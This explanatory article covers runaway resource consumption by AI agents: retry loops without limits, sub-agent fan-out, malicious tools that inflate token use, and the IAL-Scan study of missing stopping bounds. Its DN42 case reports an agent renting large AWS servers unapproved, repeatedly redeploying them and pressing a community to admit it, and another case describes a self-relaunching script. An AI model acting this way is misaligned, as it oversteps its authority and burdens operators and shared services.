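# Runaway resource consumption by AI agents within a task

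## What an agent spends, and what overconsumption means

Runaway resource consumption is a failure in which an AI agent uses far more money, computing power or shared capacity on an assigned task than the task warrants. An agent here is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. People use agents to write software, reconcile accounts, search the web and operate cloud computers, and nearly every action uses some of these resources. When the loop goes wrong, consumption can mount within hours, before anyone checks. This failure differs from an older worry in AI safety, that a capable system might gather resources for use beyond its task, because here the agent is not trying to keep anything.

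### One turn of an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A turn begins when a user types a request. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, combines the request with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and details of the working folder to form the prompt. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for an action outside the model such as running a command or searching the web. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole lengthened prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

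In the basic loop, the model ends the turn. Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call, and a long turn would eventually fill it. The Codex harness avoids this by replacing the history with a condensed version when it passes a set length, so the work can continue. Long jobs need this, but it also removes a limit that would have stopped a pointless job.

### What each round uses up

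Every call to the model spends tokens, the units of text, roughly word fragments, in which providers measure and bill model use. The totals are larger than a newcomer would guess, because Codex sends the full history afresh on every round. Suppose the prompt starts at *P* tokens and each round adds *d* more. Round *k* then sends *P* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens, and *n* rounds together send

*nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

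tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 new ones a round, fifty rounds send about 2.95 million tokens, although the last prompt is only 108,000 tokens long. A hundred rounds send 10.9 million. Doubling the length of the job has multiplied the input by 3.7.

Providers reduce this by caching the results of processing a stretch of text and reusing them when the next prompt begins with the same stretch. Bolin writes that the cost of running the model grows linearly when the cache works. The customer's bill still grows faster than that, because providers charge for each cached token on every round, though at a steep discount.

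*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 500 real software problems, running each model four times on each problem. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose costs the paper broke down further, re-reading cached history was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though a cached token costs a small fraction of what a newly written one does. Particular rounds became expensive when the agent brought in new material, such as a file or test output.

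Tool calls can use resources that don't appear on the model provider's bill. Many go to an API, through which one program requests a service from another, often for a fee per request. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent made over 15,000 costly calls in under an hour. An agent with access to a cloud account can also rent machines. One rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026).

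Heavy writing can wear out a drive as well as fill it. Notebookcheck reported on a Codex user who found that the program had written about 37 terabytes of diagnostic logs to a local drive in 21 days. That rate is roughly 640 terabytes a year, well beyond what a typical drive can handle in its lifetime. The cause was a misconfigured harness rather than a choice by the model, so this is a borderline case of overconsumption by an agent, but the drive's owner bears the loss either way.

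Some of what an agent uses has no price. A rate limit, for example, caps how much an account can request from a service in a given time. An agent that uses up the whole allowance leaves none for the account's other programs, and if the load strains the service, its other users wait longer too. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one user request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", including outside queries, code execution and new cloud workloads. Cohen listed drained quotas and worse service for other users among the results, along with an exhausted budget.

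### Overconsumption, hoarding and power-seeking

Overconsumption means using far more of a resource than the task warrants, with nothing kept for later use, as when someone leaves a hose running all night to water one flower bed. Hoarding means gaining or keeping resources beyond what the task needs so that they remain available later, as when a household fills its garage with bottled water in case of a shortage. Both leave less for others. Power-seeking is broader and can include hoarding. It means unintended efforts by an AI system to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and researchers have built formal definitions and tests for it.

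The word "warrants" in the first definition is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance exactly what a task should cost. Bai and colleagues give some idea of how much costs normally vary. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the totals differed by a factor of thirty. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

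A run at double the usual cost is therefore ordinary variation, while a run at thirty times the cost of another on the same problem is hard to justify. There is no sharp line between them, but this matters less in the cases that make the news, because no reasonable estimate for handling one faulty accounting record comes to 15,000 paid calls.

### Large bills with other causes

The size of a bill alone does not show whether an agent overconsumed. In 2026, Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, posted a 30-day OpenAI bill of $1,305,088.81. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, a team of three ran roughly 100 Codex instances, which used 603 billion tokens across 7.6 million requests. That is about 79,000 tokens per request, which is consistent with agents re-reading long histories. The instances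 reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes.

Steinberger knew what the agents were doing and wanted it done. OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, covered the cost to find out how software development changes when nobody has to economise on tokens. Steinberger also chose to use a faster, more expensive mode, without which the same work would have cost around $300,000. Whether the project was worth the money is a separate question. Asked about the return, Steinberger answered "pretty high", according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Some of the hundred agents may well have wasted tokens, which can't be determined from the total, but Steinberger had set the level of spending and OpenAI had accepted it.

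*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, caught his agent wasting that amount over a weekend. The sum is less than a thousandth of Steinberger's, but it counts as overconsumption because the tokens were wasted and Jenkins had not chosen to spend them.

A user may consent to consumption that whoever bears the cost has not agreed to. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic barred subscribers on its flat-rate Claude plans from running OpenClaw and similar agent programs, having concluded that agents making thousands of calls a day were unsustainable at a fixed monthly price. A subscriber could run such an agent deliberately, but the provider would bear the extra cost.

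A stolen API key, which lets whoever holds it charge requests to an account, can produce a bill that looks much like a runaway agent's. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a firm of three developers in Mexico whose key outsiders allegedly misused on February 11 and 12, 2026. The firm was charged $82,314 for Google's Gemini models, when it normally spent about $180 a month. Google had offered no reduction when Maruccia wrote *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. A hard cap, which blocks further use once spending reaches a limit, would have contained this loss as it would a runaway agent's. The cause was different, though, because the requests served the intruders' purposes and did not come from one of the firm's agents overdoing a task.

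An attack that works through the victim's own agent is harder to recognize as an attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built malicious versions of ordinary tools and tested them on six language models in a simulator. The tools led the agent to make a long series of wordy, unnecessary calls before they returned the genuine result. In the worst case, the model's output for an average query rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. In the mildest case, it rose about 65-fold.

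Users would have had little reason to complain about the answers. With one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task in 96.2 percent of cases, compared with a 98.1 percent success rate with non-malicious tools. Standard filters and monitors rarely flagged anything.

An agent led into a detour by a hostile tool behaves almost the same as one in an accidental runaway. In both cases it pursues the assigned task, keeps nothing for itself and uses hundreds of times more resources than it should, but in an attack someone designed the detour. An investigator who finds this pattern in the logs therefore has to check whether a tool was hostile before blaming the agent or its settings. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes research on deliberate resource exhaustion as an emerging area.

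### The name in security practice

Security practitioners classify most of this overconsumption as "unbounded consumption", a term from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks many developers use as checklists. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the problem arises when an application lets users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. It lists denial of service, financial loss, degraded service and theft of the model as consequences. In one variety, called "denial of wallet", an attacker floods a service whose owner pays by use, and the owner runs out of money before the machines run out of capacity.

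The definition only loosely covers an agent that overconsumes by accident. All six example scenarios in the 2025 entry involve an attacker. The category also includes problems unrelated to waste, such as copying a model by collecting its answers.

Unbounded consumption ranked last of the ten entries in OWASP's previous list. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August, which ranks it sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that this four-place rise is the largest on the list. Citadelo, a security-testing firm, links the greater danger partly to agents, because one request to an agent can trigger many operations.

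According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners supplied three-quarters of the weight behind the new rank, and incident records supplied the rest. OWASP had gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The rank is therefore not a count of runaway agents. The new text, as quoted by Invicti, also still focuses on outside attackers, who can use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows to set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Invicti calls this a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry.

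Since December 2025, OWASP has kept a separate list for systems in which the model acts autonomously, and the 2026 entry refers readers to it. Cohen, explaining the same entry to ReversingLabs, said that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can.

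## Loops that nothing stops

The accounting agent that made over 15,000 calls in under an hour belonged to an unnamed global financial-services company. Its job was to reconcile anomalies in the company's ledger, and it could read and write the billing databases directly. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security-consulting arm Mandiant, describes the case in a review of a year when companies moved from AI tools that advise people to agents that carry out whole operations.

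According to Churchill, the agent came to a record with a corrupted null value (a null normally marks a field as empty) and called a formatting tool to handle it. When the tool failed, the agent attempted a correction, which also failed, and it kept trying, making a burst of paid calls each time. The loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) led with the same figure.

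These numbers work out to more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. A model usually needs longer than a quarter of a second to read one result and choose its next action, so the agent was probably sending many calls per attempt or running several attempts at once. Churchill does not say who noticed or how they stopped it.

There was no attacker. Churchill, whose own firm runs agents unattended for days, blames a gap in the specification, because nobody had told the agent how far it could go. That seems fair, but each step was defensible on its own. Tools often fail for reasons that soon go away, and an agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use. The problem was that nothing outside the agent both counted its attempts and had the power to end the run.

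### An exit that depends on the model

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. Every agent runs in a loop, so looping alone is not a fault. The failure requires a feedback path, a route through the program by which the result of an action leads back to the same action. The path must keep triggering actions that cost money or add to what the program carries forward, such as the message history. It must also lack an effective stopping bound, a limit on turns, time or money that ends the run whatever the model decides. The loop is called infinite because nothing in the code guarantees that it will end, though it may well do so.

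Their worked example comes from an open-source project called bisheng. The code is a wrapper for models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. A wrapper sits between an application and a model provider, so that the application can call different providers in the same way. This one also handles web searches:

1. The wrapper sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns a message with a "finish reason", a short code for why it stopped writing.
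3. If the message contains a request for a web search, the wrapper adds the message to the history, along with a tool message that carries the search terms.
4. If the finish reason is "tool_calls", which means that the model stopped in order to use a tool, the wrapper goes back to step 1 with the longer history.
5. If the finish reason is anything else, the wrapper returns the answer and the loop ends.

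In most requests the model presumably searches once or twice and writes its answer, the finish reason changes, and the loop ends. A developer who tested the wrapper would probably see it stop every time. But only the model's output can end the loop, because the wrapper sets no limit on searches, rounds or time. If the model keeps returning search requests, the wrapper keeps sending it a longer history and the customer keeps paying. Hou and colleagues point out that a user could also cause this on purpose, with a prompt or document written to provoke repeated tool calls.

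The code contains a `break`, the usual command for leaving a loop, but it ends only a smaller loop inside the main one that goes through the tool calls in a single message. If the model's first request is for a tool other than web search, the wrapper leaves the smaller loop without adding anything to the history, then sends the model exactly the same messages again.

### Limits in the wrong place

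Many developers build agents on frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop, and the major frameworks come with limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that disabling this limit may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run passes its maximum number of turns. But developers leave these limits out, switch them off, set them to values that have no effect, or put them in code that the loop doesn't run.

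A turn limit may not stop the loop in the Moonshot wrapper. A framework that counts turns adds one each time it calls the model, but here the "model" is the wrapper, so a hundred rounds inside it still count as one turn. The framework can't compare its count with the limit until the wrapper returns, which may never happen. The method that receives requests also has a check that, judging by its name, concerns a limit on model use, but this check applies to the request as a whole and does not repeat on each round.

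The same thing can happen when one model judges another's work. Suppose an agent has a limit of ten turns per attempt, and an evaluator grades each answer and sends poor ones back. If the evaluator never passes an answer, the agent keeps trying forever, even though each attempt stays within its limit. Hou and colleagues count a limit as effective only if it constrains the repeated path. Here, that means a cap on the number of attempts, or a time or money limit on the whole exchange.

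So a reviewer who finds a maximum set in the code still has to trace the path that repeats and check that the limit applies to every iteration.

### Searching code for missing limits

To look for such loops in real projects, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analysis tool that examines source code without running it. A plain search for loops would return far too many results, since nearly every agent has them. It would also miss many of the loops that matter, because they aren't written as loops in the source code. For example, a developer may register a tool in one place and declare in another that the workflow returns to the model after each tool call, and the framework connects the two only when the program runs.

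IAL-Scan translates each project into a common set of facts: where the program calls a model or a tool, where it adds to a stored history, what decides whether it continues, and which limits apply. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks supply connections that the source code leaves out. IAL-Scan then links these facts into a graph and finds the cycles, which are groups of points through which the program can return to where it started. It discards harmless cycles, such as a loop that pages through search results.

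For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan determines what controls whether it repeats, which could be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, or something outside the program. The tool records exits that depend on the model's output but does not count them as limits. If a cycle reaches costly or growing actions and no limit covers it, the tool keeps it as a candidate. In the last stage, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main run) reads the relevant code and can remove candidates but not add them.

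The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 open-source agent projects written in Python, about 33 million lines of code. The static stage produced 340 candidates, and the language model cut them to 74. Two of the researchers labelled all 74 independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because each loop had a working limit that was hard to trace, such as a framework default of three iterations.

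Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 loops. Another 16 were tool-call loops like the one in the Moonshot wrapper, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. The rest included workflows that circle back on themselves and messages that re-enter the program that sent them. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the loops could run up an API bill, and that five could use up an outside service's rate limit.

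One confirmed loop, in a project called LiteRAG, closely resembles the accounting agent's. A planner calls a model for a plan and repeats the call until the reply is in the right format and passes a check. When the format is wrong, the code discards the error and calls the model again. If the model made the same formatting mistake every time, the planner would run indefinitely.

Another such loop is in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints. If the model returns an empty message, the code adds an instruction to give a real output and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. Each failure adds to the history, so each call uses slightly more tokens than the one before. Developers who start from the blueprint would copy the loop.

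Forty-seven projects out of 6,549 is about 0.7 percent, which is best read as a minimum. To estimate what IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers also tried Codex and a plain language model that read files one at a time, then checked the extra alerts by hand and found seven more loops. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the number of loops in the other 6,285 is unknown. Even within the 264, the plain model read little more than a third of the files, and Codex, which had three minutes per project, hit a timeout or an error in 75 projects.

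The language-model stage also discards some real loops. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the loops the researchers had confirmed. A developer using the tool on a single project might do better to skip that stage and read the candidates, since there would usually be only one or two.

In this study, "confirmed" means that people who read the code found no strong limit on the path, not that the loop ever ran away on a real user. Whether a loop runs away depends on things outside the code, such as what the model returns and what the data look like. An analyst could have seen in advance that the accounting agent had no limit, but not that a particular record would trigger a runaway loop.

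Static analysis also misses waste that occurs within a limit. An agent may make no progress yet stay under a generous cap, for example by rewriting the same file two hundred times when three hundred turns are allowed. Hou and colleagues exclude such cases because the waste comes from the content of the agent's work rather than from a fault in the code. A tool that reads only code also can't detect limits set elsewhere. A project with an unlimited loop may run on an account with a hard spending cap, which would stop the loop once the cap was reached.

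### The price of another turn

Without a limit, token use grows quickly because the agent sends its whole history on every turn, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the first prompt is 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000 more, ten turns use 140,000 input tokens and a hundred turns use 10.4 million, about 74 times as many. Stopping at turn 50 instead of turn 100 halves the number of turns but avoids about three-quarters of the input.

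Caching lowers these amounts but doesn't much change how they grow with the number of turns. Suppose that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. In the hundred-turn run, only 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens are new, so the total costs as much as about 1.2 million new tokens. The ten-turn run costs as much as about 35,000, so the longer run is still 35 times as expensive. The tokens that the model writes cost extra in both runs.

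The growth stops when the context window fills up. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the prompt in this example no longer fits on turn 99, after the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. If the harness treats the overflow as a fatal error, the run ends, and the window has acted as an unplanned limit. But if the harness retries after the overflow as it would after any other failure, the loop continues and achieves even less than before.

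Many harnesses instead condense the history, as Codex does. Suppose the condensed version is 20,000 tokens long. The prompt then grows from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens over 90 turns, is condensed again and repeats the cycle, averaging about 110,000 tokens per turn. The total number of tokens read now grows linearly, which is slower than before, but it still rises by about 110 million every thousand turns, with no limit. Condensing the history also requires an extra model call, and it can discard the record of earlier failures that might have led the model to give up.

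Hou and colleagues list 19 of their 68 loops as liable to fill the context window. They don't measure what any of the loops would cost, which depends on the model, the prices and how long the loop runs before someone notices.

### What users have reported

Bug reports from users provide evidence that people do lose money this way. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 110 entries from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, covering cases in which agents overran their budgets or could easily have done so. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents dating from 2023 to 2026. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases.

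Khan sorted all 110 rows into eight clusters by mechanism. The counts therefore include the gaps and requests as well as the incidents.

| Mechanism in Khan's catalog | Rows | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users cannot properly see | 22 | 9 |
| Context that grows too large | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that grows too large | 13 | 5 |
| No spending limit in the framework | 12 | 6 |
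| Delegation that fans out to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops rank first here, as they do among the loops that Hou and colleagues found by reading code. The agreement between such different methods is some reason to take retries seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the clusters overlap. For example, an agent that keeps retrying in a framework with no spending limit fits two rows of the table, and whoever classifies the case has to choose one.

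Khan tested how consistently people make that choice by having a second person sort the rows independently. Cohen's kappa was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Khan calls this moderate and treats the eight clusters as exploratory. The raters agreed well on hidden costs (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), and Khan considers only those two clusters reliably identified. Retry loops are not one of them, so another pair of raters might easily get a number other than 27.

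Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on the simpler question of whether a row was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment. Even so, the figure of 63 confirmed incidents involves some judgment. It comes from a separate grouping, and Khan acknowledges that no single column of the public data file reproduces it.

One user reported €2,000 (about $2,150) in unintended spending, the largest loss in the catalog but a small fraction of the accounting agent's bill. The gap is probably partly due to who files bug reports. Public trackers for open-source projects attract individual developers and small teams, while a large company with an embarrassing bill is more likely to call its cloud provider or a firm such as Mandiant.

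One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that condenses a long history so the agent can continue after its context window fills. Anthropic fixed that bug within two days, but a second report in the catalog describes the same behavior, and its log refers to at least ten similar reports filed between August and December 2025.

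In a framework called Mastra, the excessive token use came from a component that monitored the agent. When the agent had been using tools heavily, this component passed up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. Even a short loop of such calls uses a lot of tokens, and a budget that counted calls would have missed the problem.

Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it, but people seldom file bug reports about overruns that didn't happen. The whole catalog is similarly skewed toward failures, because Khan kept projects that either offered a budget option or had an issue about runaway spending in its title, then searched their trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This method can show that the failure recurs in independent projects, but not how often agents fail this way, and Khan doesn't claim otherwise.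 Khan also declines to interpret the rise from 25 cases in 2024 to 52 in 2025 as acceleration, since agent software was spreading over the same period.

As a partial check, Khan examined 20 more popular agent projects, chosen without those search words. Twelve had at least one qualifying report, and the main mechanisms appeared again. However, only one person coded these reports, using just the title and first comment for most of them.

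### Loops in code that an agent wrote

The loops described so far run while the agent is working. An agent can also deliver a program containing a loop that starts consuming resources after the agent has finished.

A user described such a case on Google's developer forum in June 2026, in a post called *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*. The user had been making a web application with Build, a feature of AI Studio in which an agent writes the code. The program called Google's Gemini API inside a loop whose exit condition was never met. The user ran the program unmodified, and it made calls continuously until the user stopped it. Google Cloud's billing support then said it could not handle the dispute and sent the user to the forum.

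The post describes the bill only as very high, and the diagnosis is the user's own. If it is right, this was an ordinary programming error. It would not be an infinite agentic loop in Hou and colleagues' sense, since no model decided whether to repeat the loop. It was costly because each iteration made a paid request, whereas an ordinary runaway loop would only have frozen the program, and because the person who ran the code had not written it and so was less likely to notice the flaw. A limit on the agent's turns would not have helped, because the agent had already taken its last turn when the code ran.

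In an older case, a script kept relaunching itself without a loop command. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code for them, and draft papers on the results. In one run, the system wrote an experiment script that launched a new copy of itself. Each copy launched another, and the processes piled up on the machine until a person stepped in. The models behind the AI Scientist are long out of date, but any agent that can run commands can still start a program that starts itself, and a counter attached to the original run will not include the copies.

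## Sub-agents, parallel tasks and oversized machines

A run can be very expensive even when every loop in it ends on time. In a few turns, an agent can start dozens of sub-agents or rent machines far larger than the job requires. Most of the cost then comes from those sub-agents and machines, so limiting the agent's own turns does little to reduce it.

### How sub-agents multiply

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It has its own loop and message history, and it usually returns only a short result. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, recommends sub-agents for taking on larger tasks without filling the main agent's context window. Context windows generally hold at most around a million tokens, and models often score better on benchmarks when they use fewer than 200,000.

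Sub-agents can also save tokens. The agent that starts at 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 a turn reads 10.4 million tokens in a hundred turns, but only 140,000 in ten. Ten sub-agents that each start afresh and do a tenth of the work in ten turns read 1.4 million in total. The coordinating agent adds to this, but splitting the work still avoids most of the token use.

The number of agents can get out of hand when sub-agents start sub-agents of their own. If each agent starts *k* others, and this continues to depth *d*, the total is

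1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d* = (*k*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With five helpers each and a depth of three, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

| Helpers per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |

Five helpers is a modest number for any one agent, and each of the 156 agents might finish in a few turns. Four-fifths of them are in the bottom layer, so the number of layers matters more than anything the first agent does. The formula gives an upper limit, because agents will often do a small job themselves instead of delegating it.

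A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't lower this ceiling. The tree of 156 would take longer to work through, which gives someone more time to notice, but all 156 would still run. A ban on sub-agents starting others would hold the total to six. (Sub-agents can also overspend a budget that they share, which is a problem for the design of spending limits.)

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), found that more than 10 percent of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week. The Next Web roughly estimated the cost of each agent by dividing Steinberger's bill by his hundred agents, and got about $13,000 per agent per month, or $3,000 without the faster mode. At the lower rate, an agent working around the clock costs about $100 a day, and 156 of them cost about $15,600 a day. Sub-agents that finish within minutes would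 cost far less.

### Inherited history

The saving from sub-agents depends on their starting with a short prompt. Suppose instead that each one inherits *H* tokens of its parent's history. It sends those tokens to the model again on every turn, so *N* sub-agents that take *t* turns each read an extra

*N* · *t* · *H*

tokens. For the ten sub-agents above, an inherited history of 100,000 tokens adds 10 million. The total comes to 11.4 million, which is more than the single agent would have read if it had done everything itself. In the tree of 156, with ten turns each, the same inheritance raises the total from about 22 million tokens to about 177 million. Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper but not free.

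A Codex user described what looks like this effect in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The user left an agent coordinating work overnight in an old session with a long history, and woke to find 4 percent of the usage allowance left. The user's wife had run the same set-up in a new session on another machine. The old session started 360 sub-agents and the new one started 352, but the old session used 2.6 times as many tokens.

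The difference of eight sub-agents explains almost none of that. If inherited history explains all of it, the history was on average about one and a half times as long as the prompt a fresh sub-agent would have sent, or longer if the count weighted cached tokens less.

One user took this measurement on two machines. The user says that everything else matched, but the two sessions may well have involved different work. Some support comes from a second user, who had Codex look through its own source code and reported that, by default, a new sub-agent receives the conversation its parent has kept, minus things such as the parent's reasoning and tool-call traces. No configuration setting changed this default, so the remedy suggested in the thread was a written instruction telling the model to start sub-agents without the history. The mechanism seems real, but there is no reason to think that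 2.6 is a typical figure.

Passing a parent agent's conversation history to a sub-agent can be useful, because without a record of the parent's decisions, the sub-agent may repeat the parent's work or contradict it. It is wasteful when hundreds of sub-agents each carry a long history that most of them don't need.

A small number of sub-agents can use just as much if they keep running. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026), by a developer account called rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, an average of about 106 million each. That average is more than the account's median for a whole run, which an earlier post put at 79.8 million tokens, 97 percent of them read from the cache. Usage can grow this large without a branching tree because a sub-agent that stays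 alive builds up its own history and re-reads it. The totals don't show whether the work was worth the tokens it used.

### The agent that tried to index DN42

Over-provisioning means renting more or larger machines than the task needs. The most detailed case involves the five rented servers mentioned earlier. Lan Tian (2026) reconstructed it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* from chat logs and the agent's own messages.

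DN42 is a private network that hobbyists run to practice the techniques behind the internet's backbone. Its members link their machines over VPNs, which are encrypted connections across the ordinary internet. On May 9, 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the project's site. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join the network and "create an index" of it. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and asked an administrator to do the registration before its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, expired the following week.

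Members told the agent to read the registration guide and to ask its owner for permission. They did not object to scanning itself. Lan Tian writes that scans are fairly common on DN42, and that people customarily announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

The agent came back with a formal registration request and a plan to scan the whole address block fd00::/8 every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post that retells Lan Tian's account. The agent argued that this speed would keep the scans "unobtrusive". It had chosen five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines for the job. Each has 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent added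 load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. It wanted "redundancy and fail-over capacity", which companies buy for services that must stay online at all times.

No set of machines could have carried out this plan. The block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. Burble, one of DN42's members, estimated that at 100 gigabits per second it would take on the order of a thousand years to probe a single /64, a standard subnet of 2^64 addresses. The block contains 2^56 of these subnets, about 72 quadrillion.

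The machines would not have reached 100 gigabits per second either. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth* states that a machine with 32 or more processors gets only half its bandwidth for traffic through an internet gateway, which is presumably how traffic to DN42 would have left. The limit for all five together would have been about 56 gigabits per second. This was still far more than the agent could use, since many DN42 members run small rented servers with links of between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second, and one of the five machines could have saturated any of those links.

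Indexing only the machines actually on the network is a much smaller job. InfoQ reports community estimates that a $5-a-month server could have handled it. This is plausible, because a 100-megabit-per-second link can carry well over 100,000 small probes a second, enough to send one to each of a million known addresses in less than ten seconds.

The agent rented the machines before DN42 admitted it. It then reminded the members several times that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

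### Extra work from the network's members

Some members argued against the plan on its merits. Others reached what Lan Tian calls "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. They had it calculate how long a scan of fd00::/8 would take. They also asked about an opt-out procedure, and the agent ended up searching for users in the chat channel and building a website that listed each participant's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent the agent to a tarpit, a site that generates endless nonsense to trap AI programs, but the agent reported that the page contained only random words.

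The agent chose the machines on its own, without being tricked into renting them. But people who wanted it to waste money kept it busy while the machines ran, so its behavior after the first few hours is partly their doing, which makes the case a less clean example of an accident. The bill came from AWS, so if the operator paid another company for the model, the tokens these people made the agent use added to the loss.

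After about a day, the operator noticed repeated credit card charges and shut the agent down. AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, which matters for spending limits. An email to the DN42 mailing list then gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The members refused. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

### Where the $6,531 went

The five machines explain very little of this sum. Take $2.50 an hour as a rough list price for a machine of this size. Five of them for 24 hours then cost

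5 × 24 × $2.50 = $300

which is less than 5 percent of the bill. If the true price were twice as high, the share would still be under 10 percent. For the five machines to account for everything, each would have had to cost more than $54 an hour.

According to Logan Kelly of the agent-control company Waxell, the operator's explanation was that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template. A CloudFormation template is a file that lists cloud resources, which AWS creates when someone deploys it. Deploying the template as a new set of resources, instead of updating the existing set, creates a second copy of everything and leaves the first running. The agent seems to have done this repeatedly, duplicating the machines, load balancers and functions.

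At $2.50 an hour, it would take about 109 machines running for a full day to reach $6,531, or about 22 copies of the original five. The number would be higher if the agent created them gradually and lower if other charges were large. When the members turned down the request for donations, one of them mentioned "30 aws servers". Thirty machines would have cost about $1,800 for the day, leaving about $4,700 unexplained. Load balancers cost only cents an hour when idle, and Lambda functions cost nothing until they run, so the rest more likely came from additional machines or from outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for by volume. Lan Tian's account has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is traffic that leaves the cloud), but only an itemized bill could show how much each contributed.

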